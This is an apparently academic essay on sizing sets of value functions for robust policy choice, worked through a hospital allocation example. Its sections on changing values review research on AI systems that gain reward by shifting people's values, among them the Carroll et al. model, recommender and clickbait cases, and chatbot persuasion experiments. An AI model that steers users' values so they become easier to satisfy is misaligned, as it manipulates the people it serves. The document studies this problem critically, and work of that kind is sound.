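To look for an error of dimension, an assessor can ask patients and ward staff who didn't help build the set what could get worse without lowering any score. For each answer, the assessor solves the problem again with that attribute held at its current level. In the hospital example, using the set with every weighting of x and y gives a predicted rise in x + y from 10 to 14.14. With time to listen (z) held at 7, the total rises only to 10.10, so almost all of the predicted gain came from reducing time to listen. The assessor can then widen the set in its existing dimensions and, as a separate test, add a function that scores the attribute. If only the added function restores the attribute, the set's size was not the problem.

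This check can't find an attribute that nobody mentions, so somebody should keep reviewing results that the value functions don't score, and have the authority to stop the system.

The assessor tests for strategic reporting by treating the current reports as true, then replacing them one at a time with a self-serving version that keeps the adviser's score for their favourite policy and gives the others 0. The table shows how much each adviser would gain from this, measured by their original scores.

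| Adviser who misreports | Maximin | Minimax regret | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of r₁ | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Holder of r₂ | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Holder of r₃ | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Minimax regret gives all three advisers a reason to lie. If they all lie at once, the rule selects A, which the holders of r₂ and r₃ like least. Under maximin, three false reports produce a tie at 0. The assessor should repeat the test with pairs of advisers, since a rule that resists one false report may not resist two.

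If the advisers' current reports are already false, the test starts from the wrong scores. The assessor can compare those reports with scores or choices the advisers gave before they knew the rule. The assessor can also ask about extreme scores in concrete terms. For example, if closing every hospital scores 0, an adviser who also gives B a 0 should explain why guaranteeing every patient a basic standard of care would be just as bad.

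## Allow for values that change, and that the system itself changes

An adviser who exaggerates misreports values without changing them, but values can also change. They can drift regardless of what the authority does. For example, residents may come to care more about the sickest patients as the population ages. The authority's own policy may also change what residents care about, which we call influence. Sizing rules can handle drift if it is slow enough. Influence is harder to handle because it violates even the weaker form of the fifth assumption, that the decision doesn't change the parameter.

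Suppose every resident scores policies by (1 − w)r₁ + w·r₂, where w is the weight on the sickest patients and 1 − w is the weight on years of life.

| Policy | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 62 | 48 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 69 | 63 | 57 |

A is best when w is below 0.375, C is best when w is between 0.375 and 0.5, and B is best when w is above 0.5. Today w is 0.4, so C is best, one point ahead of A.

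### Drift

The simplest remedy for drift is to widen the set as the last survey ages. If w can move by at most 0.02 a year, the set runs from 0.3 to 0.5 five years after a survey and from 0.2 to 0.6 after ten. Minimax regret selects C throughout. Maximin selects C for the first five years and then switches to B, because C's worst score falls below 60. An authority that uses maximin should therefore repeat the survey within five years, or the age of its data will affect its choice.

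Another remedy is to give recent data more weight. Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, work out how much more. They build a ball around a weighted record of past observations, with a radius that covers both random error and drift. Random error depends on the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. The allowance for drift is the average, under the same weights, of how far the distribution may have moved since each observation. Old data reduce the random error but increase the allowance for drift.

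Suppose the authority runs a survey every year and allows for drift of 0.02 a year. Equal weights on the last ten surveys give an effective sample of 10 surveys and a drift allowance of 0.11. Weights that decline in a straight line over the last 13 surveys are slightly better on both counts, with an effective sample of 10.1 and an allowance of 0.10. Keehan and colleagues prove that triangular weights like these are optimal for one common measure of distance when the drift limit grows steadily with time. These weights also did better than a fixed window or exponential smoothing across a wide range of problems.

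Both remedies need a limit on the speed of drift. Keehan and colleagues assume that the analyst knows this limit, and suggest tuning it in practice by how well the resulting decisions perform. A retailer can do that, but the authority has no later outcome by which to score its decisions, so it can instead estimate the speed of drift from repeated surveys. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which basic values differ between generations and priorities shift as people age, which suggests that a whole population's values usually drift slowly from year to year. It also cites evidence that temporary states such as hunger, and conditions such as scarcity, change what people want in the moment, so a single survey taken during a hospital crisis could be misleading.

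Surveys alone can't separate drift from influence. The authority could separate them by introducing its system in randomly chosen districts and asking the same survey questions in every district. If w falls from 0.40 to 0.30 in districts where the system runs policy A and rises from 0.40 to 0.42 in the others, the drift is +0.02 and the influence is −0.12.

Without that comparison, the remedies for drift can make influence worse. Suppose policy A moves residents to w = 0.2. An authority that weights recent surveys heavily will soon find that residents score A at 76 and C at 69, and will take this as a reason to keep A.

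### When the values are part of the state

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal model of influence. In an ordinary decision problem, an action changes the situation, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In this model, the state also includes θ, everything about a person that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the situation, and each θ has its own reward function. In the hospital example, θ is w.

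Carroll and colleagues define a system as having influenced a person if θ would have developed differently had the system done nothing. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ that can arise.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Bob at first scores being shown them at −100, but scores it at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Before the change he would want the system never to show them, even if he later became a believer, whereas afterwards he would want it always to show them. Most people would side with the earlier Bob. But the same numbers could describe a coach who gets Bob to take up exercise that he dislikes at first and later loves, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable.

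### Which values should judge the result

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a system when values can change. To apply them to the hospital, suppose the authority must pick one policy and keep it. Running A moves w to 0.2 after the first year, while B and C leave it at 0.4.

| Standard | Values used to judge | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Those held at the start | C |
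| Final | Those held at the end | A |
| Real-time | Those held in each year | A, over two years or more |
| Myopic | Those held now, for the next year only | C |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have held without the system | C, or B in the long run if w would have risen to 0.6 |
| Constrained real-time | Those held in each year, with influence forbidden | C |
| Privileged | One set of values chosen as correct | A, B or C, depending on the values chosen |
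| Unambiguous improvement | All values that can arise, compared with doing nothing | A or C, or nothing |

The final standard selects A because the residents A produces score it at 76, while residents under C score C at 63. Carroll and colleagues note that the usual training on human ratings resembles this standard, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

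Real-time judgement seems fairer because it counts everybody's experience as it happens, but it can reward a system for changing people's values. Over one year, C scores 63 and A scores 62. Over two years, A scores 138 and C scores 126, because A's slightly worse first year leaves a population that is easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases with one possible, permanent change of values, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if the changed person can reach a higher average score than the unchanged one. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to using real-time judgement.

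Looking just one year ahead avoids the problem here only because A takes a year to change people. Other kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait raises a user's immediate score but damages their trust later, so only a short-sighted system uses it.

Judging by initial values locks people into the values they had when they were measured, although it looks safest because the system gains nothing by changing the standard. If an earlier system had already moved residents to w = 0.2, this standard would select A and hold them there, even if they later reconsidered. It can also push people away from their initial values. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. He would hate the life once he had it, but a system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps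 him one.

The natural-shifts standard allows for only the change that would have happened anyway, so a system gets no credit for helping people improve their judgement. The constrained standard is stricter and forbids any influence. If B and C also moved w slightly, it would rule out every policy except doing nothing.

Under the last standard, which Carroll and colleagues themselves propose, a policy is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every θ that can arise. An acceptable policy is then discarded if another acceptable policy beats it under some θ and at least matches it under the rest. The result depends heavily on what doing nothing means. Suppose that without the system, the hospitals would repeat last year's allocation, which scores 49 at w = 0.4 and 52 at w = 0.2. All three policies pass, C eliminates B, and both A and C remain, so the standard permits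 A's influence. If experienced staff could instead achieve 64 and 72 without the system, no policy passes, because all three score below 64 at w = 0.4.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They assume that the designer knows exactly how people's values respond, so better measurement wouldn't remove the difficulty.

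Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, trace part of the difficulty to how value functions represent people. A ranking records what somebody prefers but not why, so it looks the same whether residents moved to w = 0.2 after careful thought or because nobody told them how the sickest patients were faring. Edelman and colleagues want richer models that include people's reasons and can separate a change people would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. They acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical.

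### Why a wider set doesn't help

A designer used to robust optimization may respond to changing values by adding the new values to the set. With w = 0.4 as the only member, both decision rules select C. Adding w = 0.2, the value that A would produce, makes the largest regrets 1 for A, 16 for B and 7 for C, so minimax regret switches to A. Maximin still selects C, but its guarantee is 63 with or without the new member, so the addition provides no protection.

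Widening the set for drift had a different effect because it added values on both sides. When w can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, A's largest regret is 12 and C's is 7, so C remains the choice. Influence adds values only on the side that favours the policy causing it. Applying a robust rule to the wider set means guarding against w = 0.2 whichever policy is chosen, but w will be 0.2 only if the authority runs A. The wider set therefore gives the authority credit for satisfying values that it would itself have created.

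So the set should leave out values that exist only because of the policy under review. The authority can then judge the influence separately.

### Putting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose doing this with constraints. They regard influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, and object that Carroll and colleagues' last standard would often recommend doing nothing. Their system maximises an estimate of people's wellbeing, but only within limits on how it may change them. It should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values and avoid increasing factual errors that affect their preferences. It should also leave people satisfied in retrospect, keep its influence within a budget, and preserve their future options when what they want is uncertain.

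The influence budget is the closest of these to a sizing rule. At each time t, the designer measures the distance between people's expected preferences under the policy and under a baseline policy. The sum of these distances over time may not exceed a budget B, and no single distance may exceed a cap.

Suppose policy A moves w by 0.02 a year for ten years and the baseline leaves it at 0.4. The distance between the two grows from 0.02 in the first year to 0.20 in the tenth, and the yearly distances add up to 1.1, so a budget of 1 would rule out running A for all ten years. A cap of 0.1 would stop it in the sixth year. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline, so a sudden jump of 0.1 would be allowed.

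The formula also compares averages, which can hide large effects. If A were equally likely to raise or lower a resident's w by 0.2, the expected w would stay at 0.4 and the measured influence would be zero. Averaging the distance each resident's w moves, regardless of direction, would correct this.

Requiring retrospective satisfaction gives little protection against successful influence. Residents at w = 0.2 think A was the best choice, so A passes. The limit on factual error is more useful because nobody has to decide which values are right. If residents moved to w = 0.2 because the authority's reports overstated how well the sickest patients were doing, the authority could establish the overstatement from hospital records.

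Kanwal and Tran do not specify the size of the budget, the measure of distance or the baseline. They add that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Somebody therefore has to set the budget by judging how much influence is acceptable, and should do so before learning which policy it would exclude.

### How much AI systems have moved people

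Two experiments from 2026 suggest roughly how large the effect is. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read fixed text that the same models had produced. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending a decision, and named no values in the instructions. Participants completed a standard questionnaire on value priorities before the conversation, straight after it, and again after another dilemma without AI.

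Right after the conversation, participants gave more priority to personal interests over social ones, mainly because they valued achievement and power more. Compared with people who had only read text, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. The standardised effect was 0.37 to 0.51, meaning the average participant shifted more than roughly 64–69% of the comparison group. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

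Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate persuasion in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. On a nine-point scale, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then briefly discussed some of these acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and others with a neutral chatbot. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating among the 47 people who returned for the follow-up fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, though only 26 people were in that comparison. Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing.

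The paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversation. The chatbot also always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people simply rate the same thing again. The neutral scenarios started close to the middle of the scale, so they would have shown little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as an explanation, but a chatbot that pushed people away from the middle would provide a clearer test.

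Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured verdicts on particular acts, which can change while the values behind them stay the same. Somebody may judge the manager less harshly because the chatbot persuaded them that the relative had hidden talents. A resident may come to support policy A because they now expect it to save more lives, without any change in w. Rahman and colleagues draw the same distinction between attitudes, which concern one object, and values, which guide choices across many situations. To detect a change in w, the authority would have to ask about several unrelated trade-offs and see whether the answers changed together.

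The effect on verdicts lasted, but the effect on values was brief. Effects on values can last longer, though, as in a 30-minute exercise cited by Rahman and colleagues that was designed to change values and still had detectable effects four weeks later. Neither experiment shows what years of daily use would do, or how much a decade of policy A would change residents' values. But a conversation of a few minutes changed answers to a values questionnaire, so an authority that collects people's values through an AI interviewer should ask the key questions again later, without the interviewer.

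### Sets that depend on the decision

Operations researchers have also studied parameters that respond to decisions. Nohadani and Sharma (2016), in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, let the decision x move the boundary of the uncertainty set:

U(x) = {u : Du ≤ d + Δx}

D and d describe the set's original sides, and the matrix Δ determines how far each decision shifts them. Such problems are much harder to solve than ordinary robust linear programs, and Nohadani and Sharma prove that the general version is NP-complete.

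In one example, a driver wants a short route through a network in which any road may be up to 50% longer than expected, with a budget of one full deviation across all roads. The route that looks shortest is 95 long, or 127 in the worst case. The ordinary robust route has a worst case of 110.15. If the driver can pay to reduce the possible deviation on one road from 50% to 10%, another route becomes best, with a worst case of 108.1.

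Paying for a survey of residents would shrink a set of value functions in the same legitimate way. But the set would also shrink if the system made residents' values more alike. Suppose their weights range from 0.2 to 0.6, and running A would bring everybody to 0.2. With the set fixed at today's range, the worst scores are 48 for A, 60 for B and 57 for C, so maximin selects B. If the set depends on the decision, the set under A contains only w = 0.2, A's worst score rises to 76, and maximin selects A. Modeling the residents' response accurately has then given the authority a reason to change their values.

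Poss (2013), in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, varies the budget of uncertainty instead. A fixed budget depends on the number of coefficients in the whole problem, even if the chosen solution uses only a few of them. Poss makes the budget depend on the number k that the solution does use:

Γ(k) = √(2k · ln(1/ε))

A fixed budget of 43 for 200 coefficients, set for a 1% risk, would protect a solution that uses only 25 of them against all 25 taking their worst values. Poss's budget for that solution is about 15, with the same probabilistic guarantee, and in Poss's tests the saving in cost ranged from under 1% to 40%. The decision changes how many coefficients matter but not the coefficients themselves, and the guarantee still requires independent, symmetric errors. Poss's budget could help an authority whose policy affects only 25 of its 200 kinds of outcome, if the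 25 value judgements could be wrong independently. But Poss's budget and the radius that grows as a language model moves away from its starting point both fail to allow for the system's influence on people's values. The radius allows for a reward model's errors, not for changes in people.

Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning, deals with predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ (here the model's settings, not a person's state of mind). A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal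 if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures the strength of that response, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a large class of ordinary online learning methods also converges to stability. A developer may therefore reach a stable point without looking for one.

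Stability is a poor guide in the hospital example. C is stable because it leaves w at 0.4, where C is best, but A is also stable because it moves w to 0.2, where A is best. An authority that starts with either policy and reviews it every year will keep it, and each review will appear to confirm the choice. Yearly reviews may also never settle on a policy. If A provoked a backlash that raised w to 0.6, and B let concern for the sickest fade to 0.2, an authority that started with A or B would alternate between them and never reach C, even though C would still be stable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods for finding stable points converge to the worst possible model. A good fit to later data isn't reassuring either, since *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape the data and still match the outcomes.

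The performative optimum is A, which scores 76 with the residents it produces, so choosing it applies the final-values standard again. A bank can sensibly use the optimum, because it loses the same amount from a default whatever caused it. But when the decision changes the measure of success, optimising the result rewards steering. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) separates learning about people from steering them, and describes performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer its participants. The authority could estimate this before deployment and treat a high estimate as a warning.

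### Whether the response can be known

Each of these methods requires some knowledge of the response. Nohadani and Sharma take Δ from data or from the application. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, assume that average demand for a product falls linearly as its price rises. In their pricing tests, modelling the response reduced the gap between predicted and actual results by up to 65%, but took 2 to 25 times as much computing time on medium and large problems. Perdomo and colleagues don't require the analyst to know D(θ), but they assume it is fixed, so using the same model at two different times produces the same data.

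Retailers can often meet these requirements, because they change prices many times and see the resulting sales. A health authority rarely changes its policy, and the effect on values may take a decade to appear. The response to a policy may also depend on the policies that came before it. After ten years of A, residents at w = 0.2 might not return to 0.4 if the authority switched to C.

The random introduction across districts described earlier would give at least a rough estimate, although residents of different districts talk to each other and a trial of a few years would miss slower effects. A rough estimate is enough to apply a limit on influence. If the authority had decided in advance to allow a shift of at most 0.05, the measured −0.12 would exclude A before the authority applied either decision rule. It would then choose between B and C, using a set built from residents' values before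 the system arrived and widened by the drift measured in districts without the system.

The authority should reopen the set at fixed dates to avoid locking residents into old values. It could admit a new value function if residents still hold it after spending time away from the system and hearing the case against it from somebody else.

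## Use sizing rules that need neither a true value nor frequencies

An authority can size its set without a correct value function to point to or a record of how often its earlier sets were right. It can ask questions until the remaining regret is tolerable, fix an acceptable score and find how large the set can grow before each policy falls below it, use larger sets for more serious decisions, or report how much of the set favours each policy. Several of the researchers who developed these methods assume that a true value exists, but each method can work without one.

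In these examples, we again score policies by (1 − w)r₁ + w·r₂, but w can now be anywhere from 0 to 1. A scores 90 − 70w, B always scores 60, and C scores 75 − 30w. As before, A is best when w is below 0.375, C when w is between 0.375 and 0.5, and B when w is above 0.5. We assume the authority must pick one policy outright.

### Ask only what could change the decision

With w unknown, minimax regret selects C, which can fall 15 points short of the best option. Suppose the authority wants to serve one official's values and asks whether the official would choose B or C. If the answer is B, w is at least 0.5 and B is best for every remaining w. If the answer is C, w is at most 0.5 and A falls at most 5 points short. An authority that tolerates a regret of 5 can therefore stop after this question, without learning the exact value of w.

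Regan and Boutilier turned this idea into a procedure for problems with many situations and actions:

1. Set a lower and an upper bound on the score of each action in each situation.
2. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Then find the value function under which that policy loses most, and the rival policy that does best under that function.
3. Stop if the loss is tolerable.
4. Otherwise, multiply the gap between each pair of bounds by how often the chosen policy or its rival takes that action in that situation, and pick the score with the largest product.
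5. Ask whether that score is above the midpoint of its bounds. Either answer halves the gap. Return to step 2.

An analyst can answer the question in step 5 without a precise number by rephrasing it as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

Regan and Boutilier tested the procedure on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown scores. It reduced the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, asking nothing about most scores and up to eight questions about a few. The gaps between the bounds still added up to 67.8% of their original total. A simpler procedure that always halved the widest gap cut the total to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. A set can therefore be large and still be enough to choose a policy. The regret-based procedure usually found a near-optimal policy within 50 questions, and needed the rest to prove that the policy was near-optimal.

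A larger test, in which a system divided computing resources between two servers, had 900 unknown scores. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the scores. When maximin guided the questions instead, they covered 68%.

Much of the later work tries to shrink the set itself. In the polyhedral method, each candidate utility function is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the candidates together form a solid with flat sides. Zhang and colleagues, in an October 2026 version of their paper, use the solid's centre and longest axis to design a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, so that the answer cuts the solid near its centre and removes one side. They also add points at which the function may bend, because a rough approximation could otherwise make them discard the true function. The table gives their results for one simulated person who never answers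 wrongly, on a utility scale from 0 to 1.

| Questions asked | Widest disagreement among remaining functions | Error of the central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.191 |
| 30 | 0.592 | 0.117 |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.293 | 0.054 |

The width of the set was a poor guide to how well the decisions turned out. After ten questions, the utility of at least one amount of money could still be almost anything, but the central estimate was already fairly close. The last 50 questions narrowed the set but hardly improved the estimate. In tests on three utility functions, portfolios chosen after 50 questions performed much like those chosen with the true function for two of them, whatever the level of caution. For the third, the most cautious setting produced a noticeably different result.

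In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) ask about the amount on which the remaining functions disagree most. They set the odds of a gamble so that either answer halves the disagreement there. They prove that the set eventually shrinks to the true function, provided that the function has a suitable shape and doesn't change during the questioning. The method in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) stops when the set reaches a prescribed size.

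For a single decision, stopping at a prescribed size wastes questions on scores that don't affect the choice. Stopping there makes more sense if new options are likely to appear, because a limit on regret covers only the options included in the calculation. Suppose the official chose C over B, so the authority adopted A with a regret of at most 5. A new policy E then becomes available, scoring 50 under r₁ and 80 under r₂. At w = 0.5, A falls 10 points short of E, so the authority has to start asking questions again. It should therefore keep the earlier answers as well as the resulting policy.

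Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, prepare for new options by asking people about hypothetical results instead of existing policies. Their 26 participants compared possible results of a US system for allocating donor hearts. The results differed on six goals, such as years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance each heart travels. The procedure took about 40 questions per person on average (range 17 to 74). The study excluded people who gave up, typically after about eight questions, so a long questionnaire may favour the values of patient people.

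The procedure was designed to estimate each person's weights to within 0.05, but that guarantee assumes error-free answers. On ten further questions, the learned functions matched 75.8% of the participants' answers. Allowing for score differences of up to 0.1 raised this to 91.2%. An authority should include check questions like these, because the calculated precision doesn't measure how well a function predicts a person's later answers.

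### When answers conflict or there is nothing to find

Regan and Boutilier's procedure treats every answer as final, and they left mistaken answers to future work. If an official whose w is 0.9 picks C over B by mistake, the authority adopts A and calculates a regret of at most 5, when A's actual regret is 33 points. If each answer has a 20% chance of error, the chance that ten answers are all correct is 11%. Many errors do little harm because the options score almost the same, but the calculated regret doesn't show when an error is harmful.

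One remedy is to discard fewer value functions after each answer. Zilberstein and colleagues also analyse answers that may be wrong by up to some margin, and they discard a function only if it rates the chosen option below the rejected one by more than that margin. If the authority allows a margin of 3 points, a choice of C over B rules out only values of w above 0.6. A's largest regret is then 12 instead of 5, and the authority has to ask more questions.

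Another remedy is to model the errors. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) does this for people's judgments of how many times better one option is than another. After each answer, the procedure ranks the options again and asks for a comparison between the leader and its closest rival among those not yet directly compared with it. For each rival, it calculates the probability that choosing the leader instead would lose more than a tolerated share of the value. It stops when these probabilities add up to less than a chosen limit, such as 10%. In simulations with a tolerated loss of 5%, this saved 11–36% of the additional comparisons allowed. Of the runs the rule stopped, at most 9.5% lost more than the tolerance. But the calculation assumes that each option has a true score and that errors follow a particular distribution, so it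 suits guesses about one person's settled preferences better than disputes between people.

Careful people can also give answers that no utility function fits. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) lists departures from expected utility theory as one cause of inconsistent answers, alongside contaminated data. For example, somebody may treat a 1% chance of disaster as if it were 5%. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) therefore estimates both how people distort probabilities and how they value gains and losses. Accounting for the distortion explains some of the inconsistent answers, but the authority must then decide whether its policies should reproduce the distortion or correct for it.

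If no true value function exists, the stopping rule still has a meaning, though a narrower one. A maximum regret of 5 means that no ranking still on the list scores another policy more than 5 points above the chosen one, whatever the rankings represent. Deleting rankings is harder to justify, because an answer can show that a guess about someone is wrong but not that a permissible ranking is wrong.

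When the members are different people's values, questions can reduce regret only so far. Once the authority knows r₁, r₂ and r₃ exactly, the smallest maximum regret is 15 points, and no further question about their values will lower it. If the authority stops only when regret falls to a tolerance of 10 points, it will never stop asking. It should also stop when no possible answer could change the policy, and report the remaining 15 points as disagreement for people to settle.

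Regan and Boutilier suggest recording "I'm not sure" as indifference, which places the score very close to the value in the question. An official who can't choose between B and C would then have a w of almost exactly 0.5. If the official really accepts every ranking from r₁ to r₂, this rule removes nearly the whole set in response to the least decided answer. When an official is unsure, the authority should therefore narrow the set only if the official says that B and C are about equally good.

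### Fix the score and measure the set

An authority that can't say how large its set should be may still be able to say what result it would accept. It can then calculate the largest set over which each policy meets that target. Info-gap decision theory, associated with Yakov Ben-Haim, works in this way:

robustness of π = the largest α for which V(π, r) ≥ target for every r within α of the estimate

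Suppose the authority starts from r₁, where w is 0, and gradually raises w.

| Policy | Target 55 | Target 62 | Target 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Holds to w = 0.5 | Holds to w = 0.4 | Holds to w = 0.36 |
| B | Holds throughout | Never | Never |
| C | Holds to w = 0.67 | Holds to w = 0.43 | Holds to w = 0.33 |

The rule selects B for any target up to 60, C for a target between 60 and 63.75, and A for any higher target that A can meet, such as 65. The target therefore affects the choice as much as the size of the set would have. The advantage of using a target is that people who have no opinion about a radius of 0.4 may have one about the least they would accept from a hospital.

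*What Makes A Good Decision?* recommends this approach when people can't give meaningful probabilities. It proposes asking what outcome would be good enough, then looking for the option that produces one under the widest set of circumstances.

The authority can also avoid putting the value functions on one scale if each has its own pass mark. Suppose the marks are 70 for r₁, 40 for r₂ and 52 for r₃. Policy A passes only on r₁, B passes on r₂ and r₃, and C passes on all three. Multiplying r₁ and its pass mark by 0.4 doesn't change these results. However, an adviser who knows the rule has a reason to set a mark that only their favourite policy can reach.

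In operations research, the target is often based on the best result at the nominal value. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (2022) sets it relative to what a decision based on the best prediction would achieve. If the authority treats r₁ as nominal, the best result is A's 90. Accepting a 25% loss gives a target of 67.5 and selects A, accepting a 30% loss selects C, and accepting a loss of a third selects B. But setting the target this way lets the holders of r₁ define what is good enough for everybody.

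### The objection about the starting point

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician who has criticised info-gap theory at length, argues in *Review 3-2022* (2022) that it measures robustness only near the starting estimate, because the calculation stops at the first failure and ignores everything beyond it. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate may be a wild guess, and there may be no reason to expect the true value to lie nearby. Sniedovich was reviewing an article by McPhail and colleagues, who had left such measures out of their comparison partly for this reason.

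The hospital example shows that robustness can depend heavily on the starting point. Suppose E is available, the target is 65 and the authority starts from w = 0.3. A meets the target up to w = 0.357, so it withstands an error of about 0.06, the most of the four policies. E misses the target at the starting point, so it has no robustness. Yet E meets the target for every w from 0.5 to 1, a wider range than A's. If the authority had started from w = 0.8, E would withstand an error of 0.3 and A would miss the target even with no error.

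The result also depends on how the authority measures distance, and no fact about the hospitals determines which measure is right. Sniedovich gives the example of a climate model with uncertain temperature, concentration and area, which have different units and no obvious common measure of distance. For the hospital, suppose the authority starts from r₁ with a target of 62, and now allows some weight on r₃ as well as r₂. If both weights can be wrong by the same amount, C withstands an error of 0.26 in each and A withstands 0.25. If the weight on r₃ can be wrong by three times as much as the weight on r₂, A withstands slightly more error than C.

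Sniedovich adds that info-gap's decision model is itself a maximin model, since it requires the target to hold in the worst case at every distance up to α. Info-gap therefore sizes the set differently but still uses worst-case reasoning.

A defender can reply that the local question is sometimes the right one, and Sniedovich accepts that such measures are useful for local analysis. For example, an authority that adopted w = 0.3 after a public consultation may want to know how far it could change w before policy A became unacceptable. Its starting point is a decision rather than a guess. Without such a decision, the authority can publish the entire range of w over which each policy meets the target, which requires no starting point. Policy A meets the target up to 0.357, C up to 0.333, E from 0.5 upwards, and B nowhere. Comparing the lengths of these ranges still requires a measure, because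 a different scale for r₁ would stretch some parts of the range of w and compress others.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, look beyond the first failure. They allow a decision to miss its target away from the estimate, but limit how fast the shortfall can grow:

shortfall from the target ≤ k × distance from the estimate

The rule selects the decision with the smallest k, called its fragility. In the paper's model the estimate is a probability distribution, but the same inequality works for w. With r₁ as the starting point and a target of 65, A has a fragility of 45 and C has a fragility of 20, because those are their shortfalls at w = 1. B doesn't qualify because it misses the target at the estimate itself. The rule therefore selects C, whereas info-gap selects A because A first fails slightly farther from the estimate. For a set of people's values, fragility seems the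 better measure because it accounts for how badly a policy fails the people furthest from the estimate. But it still depends on the starting point and how distance is measured.

Long and colleagues tested their method on investment and on managing inventory across a network, and found that it gave better results on new data. No such data exist for value functions, so the tests support the method's usefulness only in its original setting.

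Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask in *Tough enough?* whether this whole approach is plausible only because we tacitly rely on probabilities. We may prefer a policy that succeeds over a wider range because we assume that a wider range is more likely to contain the truth. That worry seems justified if the members of the set are guesses at a correct value function. If they are people's values, we have a reason to meet the target for more people that doesn't depend on likelihood. But the authority should then count people rather than measure the width of the range, because half of the range from 0 to 1 may contain almost nobody.

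### Let the set grow with the stakes

People accept a restaurant recommendation on slight grounds but want to be surer before they agree to surgery. Brian Hill's *Confidence in preferences* applies the same idea to what people want. The more important a decision is, the more confidence a person needs in the preferences used to make it. A person who lacks that confidence should defer the decision.

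The authority can represent this with nested sets, each containing the one before. The smallest holds the value functions in which the authority has most confidence, and larger sets add functions in which it has less confidence but which it can't rule out. The higher the stakes of a decision, the larger the set it has to satisfy. The authority has to rank value functions by confidence and decisions by stakes, but it doesn't need probabilities.

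| Decision | Range of w | Best policy | Largest regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year trial in one district | 0.38 to 0.48 | C throughout | 0 |
| Ten-year plan for the region | 0.2 to 0.6 | Depends on w | 7 |
| Change that nobody could reverse | 0 to 1 | Depends on w | 15 |

For the trial, the authority can adopt C without further discussion. For the ten-year plan, it isn't confident enough to call any policy best, so it should defer the decision or consult the people affected. If it can't wait, it can use minimax regret over the same range, which selects C.

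Hill has developed the idea mostly for beliefs. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) treats a preference as indeterminate when the person's confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. If the person has to choose anyway, they can use only the beliefs held with enough confidence, or they can go on hunches, using every belief, however weak. For the hospital, going on a hunch would mean acting on the authority's best estimate of w even for an irreversible change. This resolves every decision but gives up the extra caution that the nested sets were meant to provide.

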